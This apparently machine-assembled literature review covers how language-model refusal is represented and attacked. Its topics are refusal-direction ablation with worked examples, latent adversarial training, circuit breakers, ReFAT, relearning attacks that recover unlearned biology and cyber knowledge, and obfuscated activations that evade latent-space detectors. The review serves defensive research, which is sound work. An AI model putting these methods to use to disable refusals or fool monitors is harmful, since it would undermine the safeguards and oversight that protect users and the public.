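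Whether adding the attacker to the triplet loss helps depends on which judge scores the answers. With the StrongReject judge, attacks on the embeddings of Llama-3 succeeded for 29.3% of requests with circuit breakers, 12.2% with the triplet loss and 4.9% with the attacker added. With the HarmBench judge, the rates were 90.2%, 65.9% and 75.6%, so by that measure the attacker made the model less robust. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge tends to score an answer by its first few words, even if the rest is nonsense. This matters especially for circuit breakers, which often let an answer begin before disrupting it.

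Circuit breakers are still a standard baseline. *HARC* (2026), for example, retrained them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for comparison with a method that links a model's internal directions for harmfulness and refusal.

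## How does latent training change the way refusal is represented?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) seems to concentrate refusal in fewer directions inside a chat model, which makes those directions easier to find and remove. The evidence comes mainly from one study of one model. A related method trains models to refuse even when the main refusal direction is missing, which makes it much harder to disable their refusal by removing directions. Other researchers have found that several directions can control refusal, so a change in one of them may be only part of what training does.

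### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal in 13 open chat models. To find this refusal direction, they averaged a model's activations at one layer and token position over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two harmful requests produce (7, 4) and (5, 6), which average to (6, 5), and two harmless requests produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6).

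Removing the direction from an activation means subtracting the part that lies along it. For (7, 4), that part has length 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8. Subtracting 8 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to the refusal direction. When researchers do this throughout a model, the remaining refusal rate measures how much refusal depends on the direction. If the model still refuses most harmful requests, refusal must also depend on something else. Adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

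### Three versions of Llama-2

Abbas and colleagues used this measurement to compare the standard Llama-2-7B-chat, as Meta released it, with two copies they trained further, one against perturbed embeddings and one with LAT, which perturbed the residual stream at layer 4. For each version, they computed a refusal direction at layer 14 of 32, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then removed that direction at every layer and token position and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

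The researchers also applied singular value decomposition to the differences between the paired activations. The table shows how much of the variance the first two components explain, and then the share of harmful requests each version refused after they removed a direction.

| Version | First component | Second component | Refusals, own direction removed | Refusals, standard model's direction removed | Refusals, LAT model's direction removed |
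|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-trained | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

After LAT, two components explain about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the standard model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. The LAT version also refused the fewest requests when its own refusal direction was removed, but the difference from the standard version was only 3.5 percentage points and could be due to chance.

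The last two columns show that when the same direction was removed from both models, the LAT version refused 5 or 6 points more often than the standard one. The direction taken from the LAT version was also the most damaging one in every model tested. LAT therefore seems to have produced a model from which a more effective refusal direction can be extracted, rather than a model that is weaker in general.

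The embedding-trained version's 38.1% is misleading for a similar reason. Removing the standard model's direction lowered its refusal rate to 24.0%, and removing the LAT model's direction lowered it to 13.7%. Much of its apparent resistance probably comes from the poor quality of its own direction, and an attacker could use a better one from another model.

The study's title, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, fits these results only if "improves" means "makes cleaner". A cleaner representation helps researchers monitor or strengthen refusal, but it also helps anyone with access to the model's weights disable it.

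### Why a cleaner representation is easier to disable

Suppose the difference between the representations of a harmful request and its harmless partner is (4, 3) for half of the pairs and (4, −3) for the other half. The average difference is (4, 0), which gives a refusal direction of (1, 0) when scaled to unit length. Removing that direction leaves differences of 3 and −3 along the second dimension, which the model could still use to recognise harmful requests. The first component accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of the total squared length.

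Now suppose training changes the differences to (4.8, 1.4) and (4.8, −1.4). They are as long as before, but the first component now accounts for 92% of their squared length. The refusal direction is still (1, 0), and removing it leaves only (0, 1.4) and (0, −1.4). Because the differences now lie closer to a single direction, removing that direction removes more of them.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the total squared length of the differences divided by their squared length along the first component. It is 1 when all the differences lie along one line and rises as they spread out. In the example, it falls from 1.56 to 1.09. If Abbas and colleagues calculate their variance shares in the same way, the stable rank is about 2.3 for the embedding-trained version, 2.0 for the standard one and 1.9 for LAT.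 The three models' refusal rates with their own directions removed follow the same order, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Labunets found the same relationship in OLMo-2-1B, a small open chat model, and traced the concentration partly to repetitive training text. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, training pushes all the activations in a similar direction. To test this, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16. Among copies that refused at about the same rate, at least 60%, those trained on more varied first words had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the main direction.

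The training text could therefore explain part of the concentration that Abbas and colleagues attribute to LAT. Their standard model had no further training, so it does not control for the extra text. The embedding-trained copy is a partial control because it came from the same code and became less concentrated. A copy trained with LAT's settings but no perturbations would be a better control.

The first component's share rose by only about 5 points after LAT, while the second component's share quadrupled, so concentration along the first component cannot be the whole explanation either. The average difference may include some of the second component, which would make a single vector more effective. Removing the two components separately and then together would show which of them refusal depends on.

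The study is also hard to generalise from because it covers one model and one source of harmful instructions, and its main comparison uses a direction from one layer. Directions from layer 14 were the most effective in all three versions, so LAT does not appear to have moved refusal elsewhere. But removing the direction at layers 2 to 4 often made the LAT version produce invalid answers, which Abbas and colleagues could not fully explain. In plots of layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, LAT also seemed to make harmful and harmless requests harder to separate. It is unclear how this fits with the more concentrated differences.

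The small number of prompts is probably less of a problem. *AnchorRep* (2026) computed a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B from 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates, then varied the random seed, the number of prompts and the wording one at a time. Every resulting direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 to the original.

Training without an adversary can also change how a model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse by imitating answers, by imitating answers with written reasoning, or by preferring good answers to bad ones. The refusal directions differed between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the separation between harmful and harmless requests rose gradually through the network after training on written reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

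On one set of prompts, jailbreaks of Llama-3.1 succeeded 6.7% of the time after training on reasoning and 1.2% after preference training, although training on reasoning spread refusal more widely across layers. A model can therefore resist jailbreak prompts well even if its refusal is concentrated, so resistance to prompts and resistance to the removal of a refusal direction need separate tests.

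### Training a model to refuse without the direction

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built a training method, ReFAT, around removing the refusal direction. They first tested whether ordinary jailbreaks work by weakening the same direction. For Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, they collected successful prompts from four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts by trial and error) and a set of human-written jailbreaks. They then measured how the average activation changed when each attack altered a harmful request.

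All four attacks moved activations away from the refusal direction, far more than expected by chance. This movement could have been a side effect, so the researchers reran the successful prompts while holding the activation along the refusal direction at its usual level for harmful requests. Doing so stopped nearly all the attacks from working, without visibly harming the quality of the answers. The result is good evidence that these attacks depend on reducing activation along the refusal direction, although restoring that activation might also stop an attack that works in another way, because adding the direction can make a model refuse almost anything.

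Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction is close to the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. They compared it with 99 random perturbations of the same size, and directions from the last few layers ranked near the top. This is a weak comparison, since random perturbations do little harm in most networks. Comparing it with a perturbation found by projected gradient descent, as in LAT, would have been a stricter test.

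ReFAT removes the refusal direction instead of searching for a perturbation. Every four training steps, it recomputes the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. It removes the direction from the activations on some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations without the removal, which preserves the model's abilities. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes per training step, compared with 11 for LAT.

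The table shows the MMLU score for Llama-3-8B and the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automatic judges. The LAT model is the one that Sheshadri and colleagues published.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Direction removed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 65.9 |
| Refusal training only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 65.0 |
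| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 64.4 |
| Embedding perturbations | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 63.8 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 |

LAT greatly reduced the success of GCG but barely protected against removal of the refusal direction. Both in this study and in Abbas and colleagues' study of Llama-2, refusal after LAT still depends heavily on one direction, and the embedding-trained model resists its removal better. ReFAT reduced the success of removal to 10.4%. The success rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma.

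These figures somewhat overstate ReFAT's robustness, since removing the direction is the attack it trains against. On the other four attacks, which are a fairer test, it performs about as well as LAT. With the direction removed, the trained Llama often began in a friendly, compliant tone and then declined, so it must have learned to use other information about the request. Yu and colleagues did not examine what that information is, or whether it lies along one new direction or many.

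Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained model. They often pushed it to answer in another language or in heavy slang. The researchers had computed the refusal direction from plain English instructions, and a direction computed from one style of text probably misses part of what controls refusal in others.

### How many directions carry refusal?

Arditi and colleagues' method can only produce one direction, because it subtracts one average from another. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for vectors that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such vectors with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions in which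 no weight is negative.

Perpendicular refusal directions can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers removed one of two such directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose removal leaves the others unchanged throughout the network, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the standard direction.

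A search like this could find directions that work when someone intervenes on them but play no part in normal use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by using GCG to write prompts that suppress one of the independent directions. The prompts succeeded 36% of the time, so text can suppress that direction too. After LAT, several other directions could therefore remain even if the standard one is more effective.

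The position in the prompt where representations are measured also matters. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. Abbas and colleagues measured only the last token, so their results may reflect LAT's effect on the decision to refuse more than its effect on the recognition of harm.

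Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They computed directions for 11 types of refusal, such as refusing to help with crimes and declining because a question is incomplete. The cosine similarity between two types was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features shared by many types of refusal and other features specific to a few.

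Removing the direction for safety refusals separated the types of refusal more clearly. Models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction may therefore be a good summary of safety refusals, which are what LAT trains, but a poor one of refusal in general.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, go further and argue that no separate set of directions carries safety. They recorded activations from Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful prompts, then compared the directions in which each set's activations varied most. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the mathematics problems. They also found that removing the main safety-related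 directions from a fine-tuning update reduced harmful behaviour and mathematical ability together.

This conflicts with the single-direction account less than it appears to. The directions with the most variation probably reflect topic and format, and a direction can control refusal even if it accounts for very little of the total variation. The researchers also used activations from the last token the model generated, whereas the refusal direction comes from activations before the answer begins. Their results are good evidence that harmful prompts don't occupy a separate region, but they don't show whether removing a particular direction stops refusal.

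### Rerouted computation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) propose a different account, in which jailbreaks redirect computation around the model's safety features. They graphed how features in Llama-2-7B-chat influence one another, once for a harmless prompt and once for a jailbreak. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it, and "rerouting" is the average relative change in strength among the strongest paths. For example, a path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 for the harmless prompt has a strength of 0.2, and if that falls to 0.1 for the jailbreak, the change is 50%.

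Across 30 pairs of prompts, the amount of rerouting correlated with jailbreak success (0.46), but the number of suppressed features did not (−0.13). Switching off the three features the attack activated most did not restore refusal in any successful jailbreak.

With only four successful jailbreaks, the study is too small to overturn the results of Yu and colleagues. The rerouting measure was zero for all 500 further pairs, whose two prompts had unrelated topics, because their graphs shared almost no paths. The graphs also cover only the early layers, well before layer 14, where Abbas and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction in the same model. The suppressed features were active on a harmless prompt, such as a request to explain gravity, so they may have nothing to do with safety. A fairer test would compare a jailbreak with the plain harmful request behind it.

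### Is this the simplification seen in image models?

Adversarial training often leaves image classifiers with fewer features, and Elimadi also found fewer active features in a robust GPT-2. The concentration of refusal after LAT looks similar, but Elimadi measured all the variation in GPT-2's activations, whereas Abbas and colleagues measured only the differences between harmful and harmless requests. A model could represent that distinction more simply without simplifying anything else.

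A representation can be robust to every perturbation within the training bound and still fail completely when someone deletes its main direction, so the ease of removing the refusal direction is not evidence against the similarity. In the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier relies on one strong feature that a bounded attack cannot reverse. If someone deleted that feature, this classifier could only guess, while one that averages the many weak features would be unaffected. Removing the refusal direction is a similar deletion, with no limit on its size.

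A better comparison would train copies of one chat model on the same text with adversarial perturbations, random perturbations and none. Researchers could measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction, relative to the training bound ε. If LAT works as adversarial training does in the toy model, this distance should grow in the copy trained with adversarial perturbations. They could also measure the stable rank and count active features, for refusals and for ordinary text about cooking or arithmetic. If LAT simplifies representations broadly, as Elimadi's training seems to, both measures should fall on the ordinary text too. If they fall only for refusals, LAT has simplified that one decision and left the model's other features mostly unchanged.

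## Is the unwanted behaviour removed or only covered?

Most training that stops a language model from showing unwanted knowledge seems to cover the knowledge rather than remove it. Circuit breakers and some related methods hold up well against hostile prompts, but a few steps of further training usually bring much of the knowledge back. Models pretrained on data without the knowledge resist relearning it far better. However, filtering the data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests.

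### Three meanings of "shallow"

A change is shallow if it suppresses a behaviour but leaves intact what produces it. Researchers can rarely observe this directly, so they look for other signs and tend to call a change "shallow" if it shows any of them. The change may be *small*, affecting few weights or layers; *reversible*, so that brief further training brings the behaviour back; or *narrow*, working only on inputs that resemble the training examples.

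The size of a change to a model's weights doesn't determine how many prompts it affects. Suppose a model computes the answer to a dangerous question over 30 layers, and a single weight in the last layer passes the answer on. Changing that weight from 1 to 0 blocks the answer however someone words the question, but retraining can undo the change by restoring that one number. Training could also shift every weight in the model, yet only make it refuse the question in English while it still answers in Spanish.

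DPO training provides a real example of a slight but widespread change. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) studied four models that DPO had made less likely to produce toxic language. The direction in which each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream had barely changed (a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original). Most of the improvement came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons, rather than from the few "toxic" neurons to which earlier work had attributed it. Giving the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model their post-training activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement.

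An instruction in the prompt can make a model seem to have forgotten something, even though it changes no weights. *DUET* (2026) compared a model instructed to avoid Harry Potter with one trained to behave as if it had received that instruction. On a score for recalling the books, the original model got 40.0, the instructed one 4.5 and the trained one 6.0. A further prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the instructed model's score to 37.6, but the trained model's only to 7.3. The trained change held up better against that prompt, but the comparison doesn't show whether retraining would reverse it.

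### The wrapper finding

The idea that fine-tuning covers abilities owes much to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They trained small transformers on tasks simple enough to check exactly, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string. One model first learned mainly to count the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings that always contained one more b than a, so the model could solve the new task by counting a's as before and adding one. They call such an added step a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an otherwise unchanged ability.

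Deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model good at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from its activations. These results were clearest when the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 100 times lower than in pretraining. At a rate only 10 times lower, probes recovered less of the old ability in some cases. More forceful fine-tuning may therefore change the old ability itself as well as adding a wrapper over it.

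Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned six versions not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned versions and the control all wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the two versions wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%.

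The two fine-tuned versions behaved like the control before retraining but then learned to write twists faster, so they had probably kept some of that ability. The percentages are noisy, though, since one of the other versions fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps. The control also reached 81% after 3,000 steps, so a model can eventually learn to write twists even when it has no hidden ability to recover.

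### How safety training separates requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked for the mechanism behind refusals. They built an artificial language in which a request combines a task with a subject, because neither alone makes a request unsafe. For example, "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are harmless, but "design a bomb" is not. They trained small transformers on this language and repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

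Safety training separated the activations for safe and unsafe requests into two clusters, especially in deeper layers. Each request's score was its distance from the average unsafe activation minus its distance from the average safe one, so a positive score meant the request was closer to the safe average. Stronger training methods moved the clusters further apart.

Small changes to the MLP weights seem to cause the separation. They have a large effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones, and push activations in directions that the original weights hardly used. The researchers also scaled these changes up and down. For the weakest training method, scaling them beyond their full size made the model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe requests.

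Successful jailbreaks avoided this mechanism by producing activations much like those of safe requests, so the added weights hardly affected them. Ordinary safety training therefore makes a small change that affects only a narrow range of inputs. In one version of the artificial model, the most effective type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrates refusal in fewer directions, but the same study found that ordinary safety training had a similar effect in the artificial models. After that training, one direction accounted for about 62% of the spread of the unsafe activations, as measured by their singular values, compared with 12% for the safe ones. Some of the concentration in LAT-trained chat models could therefore come from learning to refuse rather than from the attacks used in training.

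### Retraining after latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether LAT makes unlearning more durable. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget biology and cybersecurity knowledge in two ways. One was gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, and the other was RMU, which pushes activations on that text towards a random vector. In the LAT versions, an attacker perturbed the activations to bring the knowledge back during training. The researchers then retrained each model for up to 20 steps on the same two documents and recorded its best score on multiple-choice questions. They measured the damage as the share of the gap to the original model that retraining closed:

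**(score after retraining − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning).**

On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. The table shows four of the comparisons behind these averages, with shares calculated from the published scores.

| Method and questions | Original | After unlearning | After retraining | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
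| Gradient ascent, biology | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% | 102% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% | 80% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% | 45% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% | 35% |

The models with LAT end up with lower scores, which is a benefit, but they don't regain fewer points. On the cybersecurity questions, both RMU models gain 6.6 points, and on biology the model with LAT gains more than the one without (28.5 against 25.6). The shares regained are smaller because LAT lowered the scores further to begin with. In these four cases, LAT seems to have made the initial unlearning more thorough but no harder to reverse.

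LAT also made unlearning more effective across different kinds of prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget Harry Potter, with and without LAT, then tested it with questions in Spanish, jailbreak prompts and extracts from the books. The difference was largest when the prompt included a summary of the books. In that test, the model's familiarity score was 11.6% without LAT and 3.9% with it, compared with 57.5% for the original model. LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

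### Tests that alter the model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make weapons. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for five of the methods; guessing gives 25%. ELM is another unlearning method, while TAR trains a model against simulated attempts to retrain it.

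| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breakers had the best balance of forgetting and preserved ability. The best prompt attack raised the model's accuracy by only two points, but the best attack on the model itself closed about 91% of the gap to the original. So circuit breakers can work across many prompts and still be easy to reverse. TAR resisted retraining much better, but it impaired the model's fluency so much that this resistance is of little practical use.

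Adding LAT to RMU didn't help here. The version with LAT retained more of the knowledge it was meant to lose, both before and after the attacks, which conflicts with the results of Sheshadri and colleagues. The two studies used different models and settings, and for each method Che and colleagues chose the checkpoint that best balanced forgetting and ability. The benefit of LAT for unlearning may therefore depend heavily on tuning.

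The retraining in this study was brief, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The researchers also tested nine versions of Llama-3 trained to refuse or to comply, including published models with circuit breakers and LAT. Attacks on the models could get harmful answers from every safety-trained version.

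Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge prompt attacks can recover. In 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 models when the prompt attacks were secret ones from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. But nearly all of the 65 models were snapshots from the eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

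Results from prompt attacks are much less informative about resistance to retraining, as the circuit-breaker results show. Across the 65 models, the pattern that explained the most variation in attack success separated fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks. The success of milder changes, such as perturbing activations or fine-tuning on unrelated text, correlated more closely with the success of prompt attacks. Adding results from attacks on the model itself to a formula for predicting the success of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) likewise found that retraining was a substantially harsher test than prompt attacks.

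### Does quick relearning prove that the knowledge was still there?

Relearning doesn't prove that a model had kept the knowledge. The retraining text might teach the facts again. Even if the facts are gone, related knowledge may make them easier to learn, just as a biologist who has forgotten a detail about a virus will relearn it faster than someone who never studied biology. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that researchers also have no reliable baseline for relearning speed. If knowledge returns after 100 steps, researchers can't tell from that number alone whether the model had hidden it or lost it.

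They propose a stricter definition of removal. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization began in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact, the resulting weights should be no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then unlearned that. To test for this, they retrained Llama-3-8B on 628 of the unlearned facts and tested it on 157 others, chosen so that knowing the first set doesn't help anyone guess the second.

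For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original model's for all three unlearning methods. The researchers gave the original model the same retraining, so practice with the question format can't explain the recovery. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, though the 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one scored 70.4% after retraining, the ratio would be 88%, but with four options per question the ratio of the scores above chance would be 45.4/55, or 83%.

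Experiments with training on unrelated text support the same conclusion. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that such training could almost completely restore the performance of models unlearned with RMU and another method. Simply rewording the questions, or including five example questions in the prompt, could also increase accuracy more than tenfold.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained new networks, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of models that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic. The new networks also behaved as if they had unlearned the skill, but they took substantially longer than the originals to relearn it. Since the two kinds of model behaved alike, the originals probably relearned faster because of something left in their weights.

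These results answer the objection well for factual knowledge, but multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure of it. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the standard biology questions, so a model can improve its score by learning test-taking tricks. A high recovery rate in Deeb and Roger's test is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low rate may only mean that the attack was too weak.

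### Attempts at durable removal

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how a common unlearning method leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights have large effects. This is one explanation for quick relearning, since retraining then needs to move the weights only slightly to undo the unlearning. The proposed remedy has the same min-max form as adversarial training on images, except that the simulated attacker perturbs the weights instead of the pixels.

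*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports inconsistent gains from that remedy and locates the problem in the activations. In the dominant directions, where activations vary most and unlearning has most of its effect, retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change. The paper's simplified theory predicts that the share reversed along a given direction is roughly

**1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),**

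where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c · σ² · T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only about 3%.

The researchers therefore forced unlearning to act on the minor directions. Their starting method, much like circuit breakers, pushes the outputs of MLP blocks towards right angles with the original outputs. On cybersecurity questions, this lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 27.3%, but retraining raised it back to 55.8%. When they added two techniques for avoiding the dominant directions, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after retraining, and the MMLU score fell by less than half a point.

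This is the most promising result among the fine-tuning methods, because the test used the split into independent facts and the model stayed useful. Avoiding randomly chosen directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6% after retraining, so the choice of direction seems to matter. But the formula also implies that a longer attack recovers more. The paper argues that the retraining signal along minor directions mostly cancels out however long the attack lasts, but this argument rests on the same simplified theory. The method was not tested against jailbreaks.

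### Models that never learned the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might contain biology knowledge relevant to weapons. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general ability, and on questions about this knowledge they scored about as low as models trained with circuit breakers. The researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

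The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, over ten times more than the fine-tuned defences could withstand. Retraining on encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breakers, with or without LAT, but did not change the filtered models' scores. The encyclopedia text can't have taught the answers, or the filtered models would have learned them too. The filtered models also knew ordinary biology, so related knowledge alone isn't enough for quick relearning. The comparison with filtered models supplies much of the baseline that earlier relearning tests lacked.

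The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breakers did not, so circuit breakers interfere with the use of knowledge as well as with recall. Combining the two defences gave the broadest protection, but none of the models withstood retraining together with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, though good training data may be expensive to obtain.

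Filtering has worked less well for tendencies than for facts. In other studies, models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn a precise fact from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency such as toxicity or compliance doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text.

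If a forgotten fact returns after training on unrelated text, that is good evidence that the fact was still in the weights. Compliance that returns after training on harmful answers is much weaker evidence that the original behaviour had survived, because a chat model already knows how to follow instructions and could probably learn to comply with harmful requests quickly even if it had never done so before. This matters for LAT and circuit breakers, which are mainly used to stop models from complying with such requests.

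## Do obfuscated activations show that the changes are shallow?

A language model can produce harmful output while its activations look harmless. This shows that latent adversarial training (LAT) and circuit breakers don't fully protect a model, but it doesn't show that they change little inside it. Robust image classifiers also fail under strong attacks, and a detector can fail without any fault in the model it monitors. The argument that the changes are shallow is stronger if many different activations can produce the same behaviour, and there is some evidence that they can.

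### From the finding to the conclusion

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that a model can produce harmful output while detectors classify its activations as harmless, even if it was trained with LAT or circuit breakers. Some types of detector were harder to evade than others. Evading detectors also made the model worse at a complex task, writing SQL database queries.

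It is tempting to conclude that LAT and circuit breakers make only shallow changes, which leave intact what produces harmful behaviour. The argument has two premises:

- After LAT or circuit breakers, a model can still produce harmful output while its activations look harmless.
- If the training had removed everything that produces harmful output, the model could no longer produce it.

These premises imply only that the training did not remove everything. Concluding that the changes are shallow also requires assuming that training removes either everything or nothing. Suppose a model has ten ways of arriving at a harmful answer and training destroys nine of them. An attacker who finds the tenth still gets the answer, just as if training had destroyed none.

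The finding also doesn't show what remained after training. The model may have produced the harmful answer through an unusual mechanism, or it may have used the original mechanism without the detector detecting it. Only the second possibility would suggest that the original mechanism had survived.

### Incomplete protection can go with large changes

A successful attack is weak evidence of how much training changed a model, as image classifiers show. Adversarially trained classifiers have very different gradients and activations from ordinary ones, yet Ganz and colleagues found that they classify far fewer images correctly once an attack exceeds the bound used in training.

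*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that, on CIFAR-10, the pictures an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one class vary in only about 10. For the most robust networks, the assigned pictures vary in about 250 dimensions. That is far closer to the number for natural pictures, but these networks still confidently assign a vast range of pictures to classes where no person would put them.

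Similarly, among language models, Elimadi's robust GPT-2 used fewer features than the ordinary version, but attacks on its embeddings still made its predictions worse.

An image classifier's adversarial training covers only perturbations within a bound, whereas developers want LAT and circuit breakers to work against any prompt, so a failure outside the bound may be less of a defect than a jailbreak. But robust classifiers also fail inside their bound, and even Swin-L makes many errors there. Some of those errors may not be defects in the network, since *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that pictures that fool the best networks often fool people too.

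The finding does rule out complete protection, which Schwinn and Geisler had already questioned in their re-evaluation of circuit breakers.

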